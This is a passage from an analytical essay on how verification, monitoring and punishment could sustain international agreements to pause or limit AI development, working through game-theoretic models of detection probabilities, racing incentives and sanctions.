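A more serious objection is that inspection could spoil the testing. Companies show an institute their models' weaknesses to help fix them. If the same findings could become public accusations, companies would have reason to show less, and a voluntary arrangement lets them. Parliament could make cooperation compulsory. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that researchers and lawmakers had called in September for a law to put the institute on a statutory footing. The government has neither ruled out nor promised compulsory testing. Parliament would also want better answers from an institute with such powers than it gets now. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

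Governments could assign testing and public reporting to separate bodies. The institute would go on testing models in confidence, while another office published a few facts about each company, such as whether it had submitted its latest model on time and given the testers the access it had promised. The office wouldn't need to publish the weaknesses testers found, so companies would have less reason to hide them. It could begin with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have signed the White House accord and already give the British institute their models before release.

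## Would visible cheating be punished in an AI race?

In most of the repeated-game models, a player who cheats gains for one round, and the others then have as many rounds as they need to respond. In a race to build powerful AI, however, a state might secretly train a model that gave it a decisive lead, meaning one its rivals could no longer reverse. It would then have little to fear from losing their cooperation. A monitor could deter such a violation only if it would expose the violation before the lead became decisive.

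### Catching a violation in time

Suppose a verifier has a 20% chance of detecting a secret project each month. A six-month project would go undetected with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the verifier has a 74% chance of catching it before it finishes. The chance falls to 36% for a two-month project. Under the deterrence condition used for nuclear safeguards, a loss about a third as large as the gain would deter the six-month project, but deterring the two-month project would take a loss 1.8 times the gain.

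Governments also need time to respond. If they take a month to agree on what to do, the chances of catching the two projects early enough fall to 67% and 20%. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a case where verification works almost in real time. A cheater would then have to finish its decisive action very quickly, perhaps within hours.

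Few formal models of AI agreements between states include a verifier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a detailed one that does. In its model, two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable, and one of them is six months behind. If this follower secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, which gives the leader 12 months to notice and respond. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower had been progressing mostly by picking up the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to pick up as it gets closer.

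During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep acquiring chips, so a violation that starts later succeeds sooner.

In Gan's illustration, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races and the other doesn't respond in time, the racer gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the verifier exposes the cheat in time, the other country resumes the race and both get 1. With a probability p of exposure in time, pausing is at least as good as cheating if

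2.5 ≥ p + 3.2(1 − p), or p ≥ 32%.

The table shows what this requires as the pause goes on.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.5% | 0.70 |

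After about 19 months, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own work, the agreement lasts only 11 months.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out false alarms and the secrets inspectors might learn. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it suggests a pause would last longer if it limited new chips as well as training.

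It is less clear whether overtaking a paused rival would be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If two countries start level, a cheater moves ahead at once, so an agreement depends on it taking a long time to turn that lead into a decisive one.

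### Would the victim restart the race?

Work on verification often leaves punishment aside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, focuses on verification rather than enforcement. But a verifier's findings won't deter cheating if the other side would rather ignore them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player loses nothing by punishing a cheater, but a country that resumes an AI race to punish cheating could bring disaster on itself. Gan's payoffs assume a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country races and 40% if both do. A country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. If the chance of catastrophe when both race rose above 53% and nothing else changed, the country would do better to wait. The other country could then cheat openly, and monitoring would not deter it.

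Gan also applies the risk estimates from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so neither country can credibly threaten to resume racing. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible. The agreement then holds until the tenth month, when monitoring becomes too expensive. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails within days unless monitoring is cheaper. So this kind of agreement works best when a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that neither country would resume it.

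The threat of a smaller response may be easier to believe. A country could train one model of the same size as the cheater's and then pause again, much like the short, one-sided punishments in Park's model of trade disputes. This would be less risky than an all-out race, but it might also deter less cheating.

### Sanctions, chips and access

Governments could also punish cheating without racing. Trade sanctions reduce the punisher's own trade but don't make a catastrophe more likely. But they may work too slowly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa because the country's refusal to let inspectors into its reactors made it suspicious. South Africa still assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979. Sanctions that take years to hurt would be even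 less of a threat to a violator that needs only months.

Refusing to sell chips to the violator is more targeted, and it requires fewer governments to cooperate because few companies make advanced chips. But the violator keeps the chips it already has. Gan estimates that a follower that needs 12 months to catch up would need only 1.3 months more if the growth of its research capacity were halved, and 1.5 months more if its research speed were cut by a quarter.

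The leader could instead cut off access to its models and research. Halving the rate at which its ideas reach the follower would add 2.9 months in Gan's model, more than either restriction on hardware. This works because the model attributes 81% of the follower's initial progress to the leader's ideas, a figure Gan inferred from assumptions about catch-up times rather than measured. Cutting off access helps less as the follower gets closer, and a follower can't use it to punish a leader that cheats.

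Cutting off a country's access to technology can punish it only if it had access in the first place. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a self-enforcing pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leader can stop sharing as soon as a verifier reports a violation, and doing so may harm the leader little. If the leader breaks the pact, the laggard can resume the work it gave up, but it has no response as mild as the leader's.

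Weak punishment may fail even when detection is likely. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which people copy strategies that earn more. Developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Skipping safety makes them 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out their winnings. If someone discovers the unsafe work at any step, the developer loses that step's payoff.

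In one of the paper's examples, a safe developer needs 100 steps, each step is worth 4, the prize is worth 10,000, and unsafe work has a 50% chance of discovery at each step. An unsafe developer finishes in 67 steps, so it expects to lose at most about 130 through discovery. Unsafe development therefore spreads unless the risk of disaster is above about 78%, even though at any risk above 33% developers would be better off if they all worked safely. The chance of discovery restrains unsafe developers only in races so long that the payoffs from the steps matter more than the prize.

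*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators who can slow down developers they catch cheating. A developer slowed to half the speed of a safe rival would still have a one-in-three chance of winning. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should have found, rather than only for each catch, because a regulator that deters violations has few to catch. The government would need to be able to spot those missed violations.

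### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Monitoring could also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

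A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ, and it chooses a safety level of s. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if

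s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, because any more would risk losing the race. It then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If the teams are tied, safety falls to zero.

When teams know only their own capabilities, a strong team expects to be ahead and can be careful. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities vary widely, it is less common for every team to be weak than for the race to be close.

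The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. When μ is 4, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

| | Teams don't know any capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
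| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Learning a rival's capability usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when enmity is low and cutting safety strongly affects who wins, as in the third row.

The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck and find that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small differences in score have a large effect on who wins. In their main simulation, the result switches when a team ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a team ahead by 0.5 wins about 95%. When a lead matters less than that, public information is safer, because teams that find they are far apart compete less.

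The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly and by 1961 had 40, while the Soviets had four. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 illustrates the danger of openness. It showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. These cases help explain the model, but they don't test it.

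### Can a verifier report compliance without revealing capability?

The teams in these two models have no agreement to keep, and they use information about each other only to decide how much safety to give up. In a repeated game, parties can use information about each other's conduct to restrain themselves on condition that the others do too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when agreements are possible. Revealing who is complying can therefore help prevent a race, even though revealing who is ahead can make one more dangerous.

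Adding a verifier to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows when the threat of exposure deters cheating. Suppose two equally capable teams both promise full safety, and each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If they keep the promise, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 1/2. A team that secretly cuts its safety a little will almost certainly win, which is worth nearly 1. But if the verifier exposes the cut in time, both teams return to the open race, which ends in disaster for equally capable teams and is worth 0. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as cheating if the chance of exposure in time is 1/2 or more. A verifier with a 20% chance of detecting a violation each month would deter one that takes six months (about a 74% chance of exposure) but not one that takes two (36%).

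How well a verifier can reveal cheating without revealing who is ahead depends on the rule it checks. With a fixed limit, such as the 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, it can announce that everyone complied without saying who came closest to the limit. Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit the share of computing power that companies use to improve their models makes this harder, because rivals also need to know about each company's total computing power, and publishing that total would help them work out who is ahead. An auditor could instead report only whether each company stayed under an agreed ceiling.

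AI safety institutes would have to be more careful, because much of their work is measuring what models can do. Publishing detailed scores for rival companies' unreleased models would reveal how capable those models are, whether or not anyone had broken a promise.

If the verifier announces that a state has trained a model far above the limit, that state's rivals also learn that it may be ahead. The verifier can leave out technical details, but the warning still gives the rivals a reason to hurry.

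The parties also need to know roughly how far apart they are to decide how quickly the verifier must detect violations. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The parties could avoid disclosing the gap by planning for the shortest plausible catch-up time, but this would require more monitoring. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust necessary for an agreement.

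### When customers do the punishing

A few models include informants who report on developers' conduct but can't punish anyone. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give this role to the media. Developers can pay extra to make a safe product. Users can adopt every product, refuse them all, follow a free news outlet that guesses at random, or pay for one that judges developers correctly with probability q.

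If every user followed the paid outlet, a safe developer would win a customer with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. A developer would then do better by being safe if the extra cost of safety were less than 2q − 1 times the benefit of winning a customer. If the outlet were 90% accurate (q = 0.9), a developer would accept a cost of up to 80% of that benefit.

This success doesn't last, because once most products are safe, users stop paying for news and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then return until users need the news again. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) finds that accurate reporting on developers can make formal regulation unnecessary, but that commentators stop investigating if accuracy does too little for their reputation. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between users and developers,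 finds that the cost of monitoring strongly affects whether developers act safely.

Users readily punish cheating in these models because avoiding an unsafe product protects them. The media model covers only harm to the user, not to society. Customers might keep buying an excellent product from a company that had broken a promise to its rivals, and a state building AI for its own military use may not need customers.

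### Racing remains an equilibrium

In Gan's model, monitoring makes cooperation possible, but two countries that accept it may still race because each expects the other to. Suppose monitoring has a 32% chance of exposing cheating in time, which is just enough to deter it. A country that pauses while the other races then gets an average payoff of 0.73, compared with 1 if it races too. If it has any doubt that the other will comply, it therefore does better to race.

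Better monitoring makes the agreement less fragile. If the chance of timely exposure rises to 45%, a country does better to pause if it thinks the other is at least 43% likely to pause too. At the start of the pause, a 45% chance of exposure is close to the most the two countries would pay for. Saving money by buying only just enough monitoring to deter cheating may therefore be a mistake.

Expectations depend partly on how people are already behaving. In one of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' simulations, cooperation continued in cycles if half the developers were safe at the start, but collapsed if only 45% were. With another set of costs, 38.6% of more than a million starting points led to every developer being unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. Cooperation could recover even from that outcome when the researchers let people occasionally try a different strategy at random, but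 countries in an AI race may not get another chance to cooperate.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies a repeated game with alarms to AI governance, but it doesn't measure the discount factor or the chance of detection. Without those measurements, nobody can tell whether a real AI agreement would meet the conditions for cooperation, let alone whether the parties would expect each other to cooperate.
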